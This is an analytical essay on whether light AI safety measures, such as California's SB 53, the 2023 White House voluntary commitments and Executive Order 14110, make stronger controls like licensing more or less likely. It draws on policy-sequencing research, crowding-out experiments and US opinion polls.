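# Whether modest AI safety rules ratchet toward stronger controls or breed complacency

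## Modest AI safety rules and two predictions about their effects

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have adopted laws and pledges on the dangers of advanced AI. Most of these measures are light. They call for companies to publish their safety policies, test their models or report accidents, but leave them free to release what they have built. People who want much tougher rules disagree about whether to welcome these light measures. Some expect a light law to make regulation normal and a stricter law easier to pass. Others expect it to calm officials and voters and give companies an argument against further rules, which would make a stricter law harder to pass.

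A *modest rule* is a law or pledge that calls for disclosure, testing or planning but gives no one the power to stop a model. A *strong control* can block, delay or cap the development or release of a model, as licensing or a moratorium would. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a modest rule for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks the law is a good first step for transparency. But ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says the law does not require a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already in use to reduce that risk.

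### How a small rule could lead to a larger one

A *ratchet* is a process in which each step is hard to reverse and makes a further step in the same direction easier. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail how an early climate policy can change the agencies, interest groups or technology around it, and so remove a barrier that had kept the policy weak. The argument for AI is roughly as follows.

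When a law requires companies to disclose information, a new or existing office has to handle the reports, and its staff learn the subject. Pahle and colleagues describe this kind of learning at Germany's environment ministry. The government founded the ministry in 1986, after Chernobyl, mainly to handle nuclear safety, and it had little experience of energy policy. In 1991 it took charge of a first law supporting renewable power, and what its staff learned from that work informed the renewable energy act of 2000.

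The law also leaves behind legal powers and definitions. Once a statute defines a frontier model and obliges developers to report, a later legislature can add a duty to the existing text instead of drafting a new law. The law produces data as well. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a choice to start with structured transparency and build up evidence. Dario Amodei, who leads the AI company Anthropic, gives the same rationale in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that Anthropic backed transparency laws in 2025 so that the evidence they produced could later guide legislation aimed at the worst risks.

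Companies also make compliance part of their routines and budgets. A company that already employs people to write safety reports loses less from the next requirement, and some firms come to profit from the rules. After decades of state environmental regulation, California's utilities and renewable energy companies opposed a 2010 ballot initiative that would have effectively repealed the state's greenhouse gas rules. The nearest equivalent in AI would be the firms that sell testing and audits.

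By this point licensing is a smaller change than it was at the start, and it may look less extreme. Whether it does depends on the *Overton window*, the range of policies that politicians can support without voters dismissing them as extreme. The Mackinac Center, the Michigan policy institute where the term began, says that politicians rarely move the window themselves and that it shifts mostly as social values slowly change. If so, a modest law may be a sign that the window has already moved rather than a cause of further movement. This seems to be the weakest part of the ratchet argument, though the points about the office, the powers and the data do not depend on it.

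How well a ratchet holds also depends on the form of the rule. An agency can undo its own regulation administratively, but repealing a statute takes a vote of the legislature. Pahle and colleagues give several cases in which California turned agency measures into statutes. A voluntary pledge is easier to reverse than either, since the company can drop it.

Opponents of regulation also seem to believe in the ratchet. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that AI companies opposed SB 53 as the first step down a slippery slope, even though it was milder than the bill Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. This is weak evidence because opponents have strong incentives to make almost any regulation sound radical, as a participant in the advocates' 2024 dispute remarked on the forum thread *tlevin's Shortform*.

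### How a small rule could block a larger one

According to the complacency claim, people who had worried about AI hear that the same small rule is now law. If they wrongly conclude that the risk is under control, the rule has caused *false reassurance*, and they may stop asking for anything tougher. *Crowding out* is a fall in political demand for a strong measure because a weaker one is already in place. It can happen even when nobody is mistaken, since a legislator may know that the law is weak and still use it to answer constituents' letters. Pahle and colleagues are interested in ratchets, but they record the same fear among supporters of carbon pricing, who suspect that other climate policies crowd it out. They also warn of "bad" lock-in, in which a flawed early policy prevents later strengthening.

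Political effort is also limited. A modest bill takes up committee time and donors' money that could have gone to a stronger one, and its sponsors may feel that they have already dealt with AI.

Companies can then point to their compliance. *Safety-washing* means presenting weak or unrelated measures as safety work to gain trust or avoid stricter rules. *Safetywashing* (2024) uses the word more narrowly, for presenting a more capable model as a safer one by reporting scores on safety tests that rise with general capability anyway. In a political version of the worry, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that weak regulation legitimizes business as usual and is as harmful as no regulation. They cite facial recognition. In 2019, as calls grew for a ban on police use, several technology companies switched from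 resisting regulation to endorsing it. Washington State eventually passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that prescribed optional audits and consultation. This example shows a company getting a weak law it liked, but the complacency claim also requires that a ban would otherwise have passed, which the example doesn't establish.

A modest rule can also block stricter ones without reassuring anybody. *Legal preemption* occurs when a higher level of government's law displaces state or local law. A preemptive law may set a *floor*, which lets lower governments set stricter rules, or a *ceiling*, which forbids them to. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that a floor leaves other regulators room to correct a poor or outdated standard, whereas a ceiling puts every decision in one institution and can stop the law from developing. This distinction helps explain why ARI considers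 SB 53 acceptable as one state's start but inadequate as a national standard.

In the US, state action has led to national regulation in one case and to a federal law weaker than the state's in another. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, recount that Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that barred such state rules and set a far weaker national standard. California set the first US limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. When New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own, manufacturers that had fought regulation asked for a national standard. Congress authorized federal emission rules in 1965 and overrode state rules in 1967, but allowed California alone to seek a waiver. In both cases, a state acted first and an industry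 feared that many more would follow. Fu and Phillips-Robins attribute the Vermont law's defeat partly to broad expert agreement that the foods posed no additional risk, which left the law with few informed defenders.

### When a modest rule is worth having

Anyone deciding whether to back a modest rule has to set the good it does now against its effect on what comes later. Let b be the direct value of the modest rule and V the value of having strong controls in force in time. Let p0 be the chance of getting those controls without the modest rule, and p1 the chance with it. The expected value is p0 × V without the rule and b + p1 × V with it, so the rule is worth having when

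b + (p1 − p0)V > 0.

People who expect a ratchet think a modest rule raises the chance of strong controls (p1 > p0), while those who expect complacency think it lowers that chance (p1 < p0). A rule that breeds some complacency can still be worth having if its direct benefit, b, exceeds the expected loss from making strong controls, valued at V, less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that b = 2 and V = 40 in the same unit. The rule then breaks even if it lowers the chance of strong controls by 2/40, or 5 percentage points. If it lowers the chance from 20% to 17%, the expected loss is 0.03 × 40 = 1.2, which leaves a net gain of 0.8. If it lowers the chance from 20% to 12%, the expected loss is 0.08 × 40 = 3.2, which leaves a net loss of 1.2.

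The larger V is relative to b, the less complacency is tolerable. With V at 400, the tolerable fall is half a percentage point. People who think survival depends on strong controls are roughly in this position. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for example, calls a light-touch approach "extremely unsafe" and finds no credible story in which it stays stable for long. Its research agenda still includes light interventions that might ease a transition to something stronger, and on these numbers little else about a light intervention matters much.

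The value of b can also be negative. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between a regulator, the creators of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it for particular uses. Weak safety rules on the specialists alone can make the final product less safe, while suitable standards on both groups can improve safety and performance together. If b is −1 and V is 40, a modest rule would have to raise the chance of strong controls by more than 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile.

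The formula is crude because it treats b as the same whether or not strong controls arrive, although a strong law might replace the modest one and end its benefits early. p0 also has to account for what advocates would have done with the time and money they spent on the modest rule.

Whether a modest rule helps depends on how soon strong controls are needed. Ratchets are slow, and Amodei complains that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in the several years that Congress may take to act. Suppose that a modest rule adds 10 points to the chance of strong controls over fifteen years through its office, powers and data, and takes away 8 points through complacency. The net effect is +2 points, and the rule is worth 2 + 0.8 = 2.8. If controls have to be in force within three years, the office has barely hired anyone, so the gain shrinks to 1 point, while reassurance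 works at once and still takes away 8. The net effect is then −7 points, and the rule is worth 2 − 2.8 = −0.8.

However, a near deadline also lowers p0, and the loss from complacency can be at most p0 × V. If strong controls had only a 4% chance of arriving in time, the largest possible loss would be 1.6, which is less than b, so the modest rule would be worth having whatever its effect on public opinion. The case against modest rules is therefore strongest for someone who thinks that time is short but strong controls are achievable.

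### What each claim predicts

Several observations would favor one claim over the other.

| Where to look | Ratchet | Complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Later bills | Sponsors build on the modest rule and reuse its definitions or its office | Opponents cite the modest rule as proof that nothing more is needed |
| Public demand | Support for strong controls holds or grows after the rule passes | Support falls, most of all among people who overrate the rule |
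| Companies | Firms that comply soften toward the next step | Firms that comply cite their compliance against the next step |
| The responsible office | Its staff and powers grow | It stays small and its reports change nothing |
| Higher levels of government | They adopt the rule as a floor | They adopt it as a ceiling |

A few years without a strong law would fit either column. So would a company's support for the modest rule, since the company might back it as a foundation for stronger rules or as a shield against them. Backlash fits neither column well. Albergotti reported that the White House saw SB 53 as another reason to push for a federal block on state AI regulation. Such a block would lower p1 because the modest rule had alarmed its opponents, even though it had reassured no one.

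### The missing counterfactual

Nobody observes both p0 and p1, because a legislature either passes the modest rule or does not, and what would have happened otherwise stays unknown. The order of events cannot show what effect the rule had.

US drug law tightened in steps that look like a ratchet, but disasters explain the timing better than the earlier laws do. According to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*, Congress banned interstate trade in misbranded and adulterated drugs in 1906, required evidence of safety before sale in 1938, and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. The FDA had called for a complete overhaul of the 1906 law in 1933, but the bill stalled. Another FDA history recounts that Congress passed a revised version only after a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, had killed 107 people. The 1962 law followed the discovery that the sleeping pill thalidomide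 had caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. The earlier laws may still have helped, and perhaps were needed too, since a bill was already pending when the elixir killed people in 1937, and an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market.

The difficulty remains even when more cases are studied. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences toward carbon pricing. But growing concern about the climate could produce the same pattern, with mild policies first and stringent ones later, even if the mild policies had no effect on the later ones.

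Amodei's case is ambiguous in the same way. He supported transparency laws in 2025 and a year later wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models. He explains the change largely by new evidence of danger, especially the cybersecurity risks that emerged with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, so he might have called for that power even if SB 53 had never passed. Two commenters on the forum essay *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* disagreed about the effect of the same executive order on AI. One thought that acting by executive order had tended to reduce the chances of further policies, and the other thought it had brought regulation of training further into the Overton window.

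Pahle and colleagues set a demanding standard for saying that one policy led to another. An analyst should show that a barrier existed, explain how exactly the earlier policy helped to overcome it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a consequence. They concede that this is very hard to do rigorously. For AI measures only a few years old, a workable substitute is to put the same questions to each one:

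- How did companies, officials and the public receive it?
- Who later cited it, and as grounds for doing more or for doing less?
- What followed, in law and in company conduct?
- What else could explain that, such as an accident, an election, a new model or a change in opinion already under way?

Citations of an existing law in debates over a new one are the most direct evidence for either prediction, but people often cite laws to support positions they already hold. A senator who would have introduced a bill anyway will name an existing law as precedent, and a lobbyist who would have fought any bill will call the existing law sufficient. A citation is stronger evidence when the speaker has changed position, or when the new bill reuses the existing law's definitions, thresholds or staff.

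## Experiments and polls on whether modest measures reassure people

For public opinion, at least, researchers can estimate what would have happened without a modest measure. They tell a random part of a sample about the measure, ask everyone whether they support a stronger one, and compare the answers with those of people who heard nothing. Researchers have run many such experiments on environmental policy, where the modest measure is usually a company's pledge, energy saving at home or a climate-friendly investment, and the strong one is a ban, a tax or a climate law. The results conflict, but they follow a pattern that is useful for thinking about AI rules.

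### Company pledges and demand for law

The main evidence that companies' self-regulation can crowd out government regulation comes from Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They propose that a firm can adopt modest limits on itself to avoid much stricter ones. Malhotra, writing for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), says the firm signals to citizens, activists and politicians that it is already working on the problem and that burdensome regulation is unnecessary.

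The researchers tested this on three groups that press for environmental regulation: voters, activists and government officials. The bird conservation organization Audubon helped them reach the activists. The questions covered six environmental issues, including a proposed ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. Participants learned about voluntary programs in which firms limited their own behavior, and the researchers compared their support for government rules. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation.

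The effect depended on how many firms took part. In the published article, it was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. In the 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues found it only when nearly all had joined. A likely reason is that holdouts strengthen the case for a law. If a tenth of an industry refuses to sign, that tenth may well include the worst offenders, and a voluntary program cannot reach them.

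A later attempt to repeat the result found much less. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) describes two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 participants, recruited to be representative of the US population. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the usual label for companies' voluntary efforts on social problems.) The experiments used real companies and real marketing material.

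In the first experiment, only some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste. Participants also learned either that Coca-Cola supported a proposed bottle deposit law, that it opposed the law, or nothing about its position. Coca-Cola has taken both sides in different places, so the experiment required no deception. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. They made the company look more moral and credible, but did not make its position on the law more influential. This is some evidence against the worry that a company can use the goodwill from a pledge to fight regulation, at least among the general public.

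Kim and colleagues designed their second experiment to favor crowding out. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views on them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect there. They told participants about Walmart's efforts to limit the chemicals, added an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, and gave everyone arguments against regulation so that opposing it would feel respectable. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points on a 100-point scale when they compared different people, and by about 5 points when they compared the same people before and after.

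The small overall effect seems to have hidden two larger, opposing effects. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, and this belief was associated with more support for regulation. They also thought somebody was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support. So the same pledge produced something like a ratchet and something like complacency in the same people, and the two roughly cancelled out. They might not cancel out for another pledge or industry.

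Kim and colleagues also repeated the condition in which a whole industry takes part and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had absorbed the information, support fell by less than two points out of 100, which was marginally statistically significant. Near-universal participation may therefore cause crowding out, but only a little among ordinary voters. The replication did not cover activists or officials, and Kim and colleagues say their studies reveal little about firms that lobby regulators directly or about which causes campaigners choose.

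Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, tested whether a company's change of practice crowds out support for regulation or draws attention to something that needs regulating. In two studies of contested practices, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, they found that announcing a change in corporate practice can raise support for a law requiring that change, with effects that differ by political orientation. Kim and colleagues summarize earlier work with similar results, in which commitments by individual firms moderately increased support, particularly among conservatives. Conservatives who distrust regulators may reasonably take a company's voluntary adoption of a rule as a sign that businesses can tolerate it.

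Dana and Nadler asked about a law that would require what the company had already agreed to do, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the voluntary program. A pledge could easily make the public more willing to write it into law and less willing to go beyond it. For AI, voluntary testing would then help bring about compulsory testing but do nothing for licensing, or make it less likely.

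### Small steps and the carbon tax

Experiments on climate policy have found larger effects, though they usually tested a different kind of small measure. *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (Werfel, 2017) found that saving energy at home can reduce public support for government action by making people feel that enough progress has been made. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reported a similar result from an experiment in New Zealand. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, the 1,846 respondents owned small rural properties, and some of them first read about how much individual action on energy and waste matters for the climate. This group was less supportive of climate policy for agriculture. The effect on support for biodiversity policy was weaker, so the reading had not simply turned people against environmental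 rules in general.

*Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments in which people considered a carbon tax and a nudge, a change in how a choice is set up that leaves people free to choose otherwise. The nudge was to enroll households in green energy plans by default. In the first experiment, according to Carnegie Mellon University, more than 70% of participants supported the tax when it was the only option, and 55% did when the nudge was also available. Both policies could be adopted together, but many participants treated the nudge as a substitute for the tax. The nudge also reduced support for the tax in the experiment whose participants were involved in policymaking.

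The effect disappeared when Hagmann and colleagues played down the tax's economic cost to participants and told them how little the nudge would achieve. They suggest that people take a nudge as a promise of a quick fix, which is attractive because the alternative is expensive. Consistent with this, *Moderating spillover* (2021) reports that thinking about one's own sustainable behavior rarely reduced support for climate policy, and did so only when the policy's costs fell on individuals rather than on industry. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, reviews this literature and advises campaigners to present small actions as steps toward a higher goal. The equivalent for a legislator would be to introduce a transparency law as the first part of a longer program and to be frank about how little it does alone.

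Most of these experiments measure what people say in a survey. A more demanding test took place in Switzerland shortly before a real referendum on a climate law. In *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?* (2023), an early version of the study, researchers gave some of a representative sample of 2,051 people the chance to invest in a climate-conscious fund. The participants seemed to overestimate what the fund achieved, but they were no less willing to support the law. The final version, *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), measured political donations as well as voting intentions and repeated the experiment in the United Kingdom with similar results. Its estimates are inconsistent with green investing reducing political support for climate action, and suggest that it modestly increases that support.

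People in the Swiss study overestimated how much a small measure was doing, which is a large part of false reassurance, but this did not lower their demand for the large measure. The complacency claim usually fails to distinguish such a mistaken belief from a drop in demand. Evidence that voters overrate an AI law would therefore not be enough to show that the law had reduced anyone's support for licensing.

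### A regulator who waits

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) presents a formal model in which the mere possibility of self-regulation delays government action. False reassurance doesn't cause the delay, because the firm and the regulator in the model know everything relevant about each other.

The firm would most like not to change. If it has to, it prefers to regulate itself, since official regulation brings the same obligations plus red tape. The regulator wants the firm to change, and it also prefers self-regulation, which saves the cost of inspectors. Either can end the game at any moment, the firm by regulating itself or the regulator by imposing regulation, and neither step can be undone.

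If the regulator expects the firm to act very soon, it will wait and save the money. But if the regulator is sure to wait, the firm is under no pressure and has no reason to act. If the regulator is about to step in, the firm will rush to act first, which makes waiting attractive to the regulator again. No fixed plan is stable for both, but it is stable for each to act at an unpredictable time, with a constant chance of acting each year that leaves the other just willing to wait.

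This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what the chances would be. The change is worth 10 a year to the regulator, minus 2 a year in administration if it has to regulate the firm itself. The change costs the firm 4 a year, and red tape from regulation would add another 2. Both discount the future at 5% a year, so a cost of 2 a year forever is equivalent to 40 today.

- Each year of waiting costs the regulator a net benefit of 8. It is just willing to wait if there is a 20% chance each year that the firm will act and save it administrative costs worth 40, because 20% of 40 is 8.
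- Each year of delay saves the firm 4. It is just willing to delay if there is a 10% chance each year that the regulator will step in and impose red tape worth 40, because 10% of 40 is 4.

Together these give a 30% rate per year of something happening, and an average delay of a little over three years. Without the option of self-regulation, the regulator would have stepped in on the first day. The regulator gains nothing from the option, because its losses from the delay exactly cancel what it hoped to save on inspectors. The firm gains because it avoids the cost of the red tape. Activists, who benefit equally from either kind of regulation, lose about a seventh of the value they would have had from immediate action.

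The delay is longer when regulation is costly to administer. If the regulator's cost rises from 2 to 5 a year, it will tolerate a firm that acts at a rate of only 5% a year, and the average delay doubles to almost seven years. Yet the regulator is then more likely to be the one that eventually acts, with a chance of two in three instead of one in three, because the firm hardly ever does. An agency that has to build expertise in frontier AI from nothing would have high administrative costs, so in this model it would tolerate a long wait for companies to regulate themselves. A modest law that trained the agency's staff and lowered those costs would shorten the wait, which is another form of the ratchet argument about the responsible office.

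Egorov and Harstad's model also includes activists who can boycott the firm. When a regulator is present, a boycott makes the regulator more likely to step in but does not make the firm more likely to regulate itself. In a later article, *Boycotts are more likely to be effective*, Egorov and Harstad (2018) expect boycotts to be rare in concentrated industries, where regulators end up settling the issue. Frontier AI fits that description because it has few companies, though users can boycott one easily by switching to another chatbot.

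The model assumes that a firm cannot take back its promise and that the promise does as much good as official regulation would. Both assumptions favor self-regulation, and neither is true of an AI company's pledge to publish a safety policy. A regulator who understood this would have less reason to wait than the one in the model, so a regulator who waited a long time because of weak pledges would either be overrating them or not have much wanted to act in the first place.

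### American opinion after the pledges and laws

If modest AI measures reassured the public on a large scale, worry about AI should have fallen after 2023. Leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House that year, the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California enacted SB 53 in 2025. In the longest-running repeated survey covered here, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked US adults since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel.

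| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT spread, and has stayed within two points of that level since. The measures did not bring it back down. But the question is about feelings, and people can worry about AI without wanting a law. Pew's introduction to the question was also slightly different in 2021, though the 14-point rise came later.

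Another repeated survey, Gallup's annual poll with Bentley University, moved for two years as the complacency claim predicts. Attitudes to AI improved, then cooled in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. The improvement coincided with the first wave of pledges and laws, but also with millions of people trying chatbots and finding them useful, which seems a likelier cause. The reversal came when more AI laws were in force than before.

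Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys from 2026 to see how much the wording mattered. The wording changed the numbers a good deal, and many people chose a middle answer when a survey offered one, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Roser also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, which suggests that the public does not believe the risk is under control.

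The surveys on regulation itself each show opinion at one time, not how it changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of adults in mid-2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* adds that 43% of the people who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country agreed. In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research center of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, 64% said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

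We can't tell from this evidence how high demand would have been without the pledges and laws. AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, so we might have expected concern to rise. Perhaps something held it down, and modest measures could be part of the reason. A stable average can also hide shifts in opposite directions. Roser found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited in Pew's latest survey, and Pew's headline was that Democrats are "now" the more worried party. AP-NORC found a wider gap, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying that AI was moving too fast. Who is president may affect these figures more than any AI law does.

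The evidence is also American, and pledges might work differently on a public that starts out hopeful about AI. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled.

### How many people know that the measures exist

Participants in an experiment learn about the small measure because the researcher tells them, but outside the experiment, most people may never hear of it. For example, Caputo (2023) surveyed American egg consumers about grocery stores' pledges to sell only cage-free eggs. Although public support for these pledges was high, and people buy eggs often and in stores they visit themselves, 56% of consumers did not know whether their own store had made a pledge, and only 19% believed that it had.

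A state law on what AI developers must publish is much further from daily life. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of US and UK surveys by the research institute GovAI, found that awareness of AI itself was growing but uneven. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with a podcast on AI, that surveys of the general public have to avoid technical terms, and that on some AI questions around a fifth of respondents say they are not sure. Probably few respondents could describe what SB 53 requires of frontier developers.

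Any effect on the public as a whole is smaller when few people know about a law. Suppose that 19% of people knew about an AI law, as with the eggs, and that it lowered their support for strong controls by 15 points, as the nudge did for the carbon tax. Overall support would fall by about 3 points. If the effect were instead two points, the most that Kim and colleagues found, overall support would fall by less than half a point. AP-NORC's poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points, so the margin for a change between two such polls is about 4. The polls can therefore rule out a collapse in demand for strong controls, but they could not detect crowding out of the size that the experiments make plausible.

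People also have to trust whoever is offering the reassurance. Semafor reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. This distrust makes it harder for companies' pledges to politicians to reassure people.

### From bees and carbon taxes to AI

Near-universal participation is easy to achieve in AI because only a few companies train frontier models, and most of the leading ones have signed some pledge. The usual complaint about holdouts is therefore weaker than it would be for farming or packaging. A law achieves full participation automatically, since it binds every company it covers. If Malhotra and colleagues are right about participation, AI measures are the type most likely to crowd out stronger ones. When a few firms do stay out, those that take part may instead support regulation.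 Egorov and Harstad describe work by Lyon and Salant in which a firm that activists have forced to cut its emissions then supports regulation so that its competitors bear the same cost.

Cost, by contrast, suggests that modest AI rules are less likely to weaken support for stronger ones. A carbon tax raises the price of fuel for everybody, and the climate experiments found crowding out mainly where people expected to pay. Licensing for frontier developers would fall on a few very rich companies, so voters have less reason to prefer a cheaper substitute. That could change if voters came to believe that they would pay through lost jobs, slower growth or the loss of a lead over China, which is how opponents of strong AI controls tend to describe the cost. A transparency law could then reduce support for stronger controls, as the green energy nudge did for a carbon tax.

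A statute, unlike a company's promise, is also evidence of what government can do. Kim and colleagues suggest that voluntary efforts can raise support for regulation by making it seem more feasible. A working AI law would presumably do this better than a pledge, since it shows that a legislature can pass such a law and that the industry survives. But people may also be more likely to think the problem is solved after a law than after a pledge. The environmental experiments used corporate and household action as the small measure, or in Hagmann's case a nudge, so they do not show which effect would be larger for a statute.

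Timing matters too. Hagmann and colleagues showed people the small and large measures together, which resembles a session in which a weak bill and a strong bill compete for votes. The pledge experiments described a small measure that already existed, and they found the smallest effects on the public. The risk of crowding out may therefore be greatest while both bills are pending. All these studies measured opinion soon after people had read a short text, but a law stays in place for years, during which people may forget it or a new accident may remind them that the problem remains.

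Modest measures are most likely to reassure people who follow AI policy for a living, such as legislators, their staff and campaigners, because they know the measures exist. The experiments that reached such people, by Malhotra and colleagues and by Hagmann and colleagues, found crowding out. This evidence is thin, but it points more clearly toward complacency than the evidence on voters does. Most voters already favor more regulation. If 65% think the government has done too little, losing two or three points would still leave a large majority. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who commented on the Annenberg survey, described the public as waiting to see what politicians will do.

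## The White House voluntary commitments and the 2023 executive order

On July 21, 2023, US President Joe Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. This was the first modest AI measure to cover most of the leading developers. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

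The commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) deal mainly with testing, security and disclosure. The companies promised to have insiders and outside experts red-team all major releases, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Testers would check whether a model was biased, could copy itself, or could help someone break into computers or build a biological or chemical weapon. The companies also promised to guard their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would publish a report on each significant new model, make AI-generated audio and images identifiable, and share information about dangers with each other and with governments. The last two commitments were loose promises to study social risks and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate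 change.

The Associated Press (2023), in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow...*, noted that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could release a model as strong as GPT-4 without any obligations for it. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered any model stronger than the signing company's own best, which mattered because most of the new signatories were well behind the frontier.

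The legal commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce the pledges. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, but it would have had trouble proving that a company broke a promise as vague as "empowering trust and safety teams".

### A bridge to law or a substitute for it

The White House called the pledges "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said he would introduce legislation building on the pledges, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023).

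Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, called the pledges "just the beginning" in the *Statement of U.S. Sen. Mark R. Warner on White House Action* (2023). In letters to the companies dated August 16, Warner (2023) called the pledges an important improvement and asked for more commitments, including on monitoring models after release.

When Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on July 25, he called the pledges "unspecific and unenforceable", but he also thought they proved that security testing and transparency were achievable and would not stifle innovation (*Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). He then listed the rules he wanted, starting with licenses for companies doing high-risk AI development. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former Biden adviser, made a similar point about feasibility,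 according to Common Dreams (2023). Kim and colleagues thought a voluntary effort might increase support for regulation in this way. However, Blumenthal presented licensing as an idea from earlier hearings, so he would probably have asked for it without the pledges.

Critics outside Congress mostly thought the pledges inadequate rather than harmful. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, doubted that technology companies would keep a voluntary pledge or support strong regulation. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted Congress and regulators to impose enforceable rules (EPIC, 2023). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute came closest to calling the pledges a substitute for law, objecting that companies negotiating behind closed doors would never volunteer for anything that threatened their business models. The philosopher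 Toby Ord was more positive, calling the pledges a "modest, but necessary, step" on what he hoped would be a much longer path. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), said the pledges had to lead to binding regulation.

In *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right* (2023), published by the think tank ITIF, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar made the case for relying on voluntary commitments, arguing that governments and companies can create and revise them much faster than laws. That is a reason to begin with pledges, but not necessarily to stop there. Schumer, Warner and Blumenthal all cited the pledges as grounds for doing more. This is weaker evidence against complacency than it looks, because a legislator who feels reassured will usually just move on to another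 subject.

Company statements are also hard to interpret. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed a licensing regime for highly capable models. Microsoft had already proposed licensing in May, before the pledges existed, so his support is not clear evidence that they made the company more open to stronger rules. Smaller competitors also feared that expensive rules would entrench companies like Microsoft.

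### Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Most of it told federal agencies what to do about AI in their own fields, but section 4.2 made part of the voluntary agenda compulsory. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or planning to, had to report to the federal government on three things:

- the training itself and how the company was protecting it
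- who held the model's weights and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests

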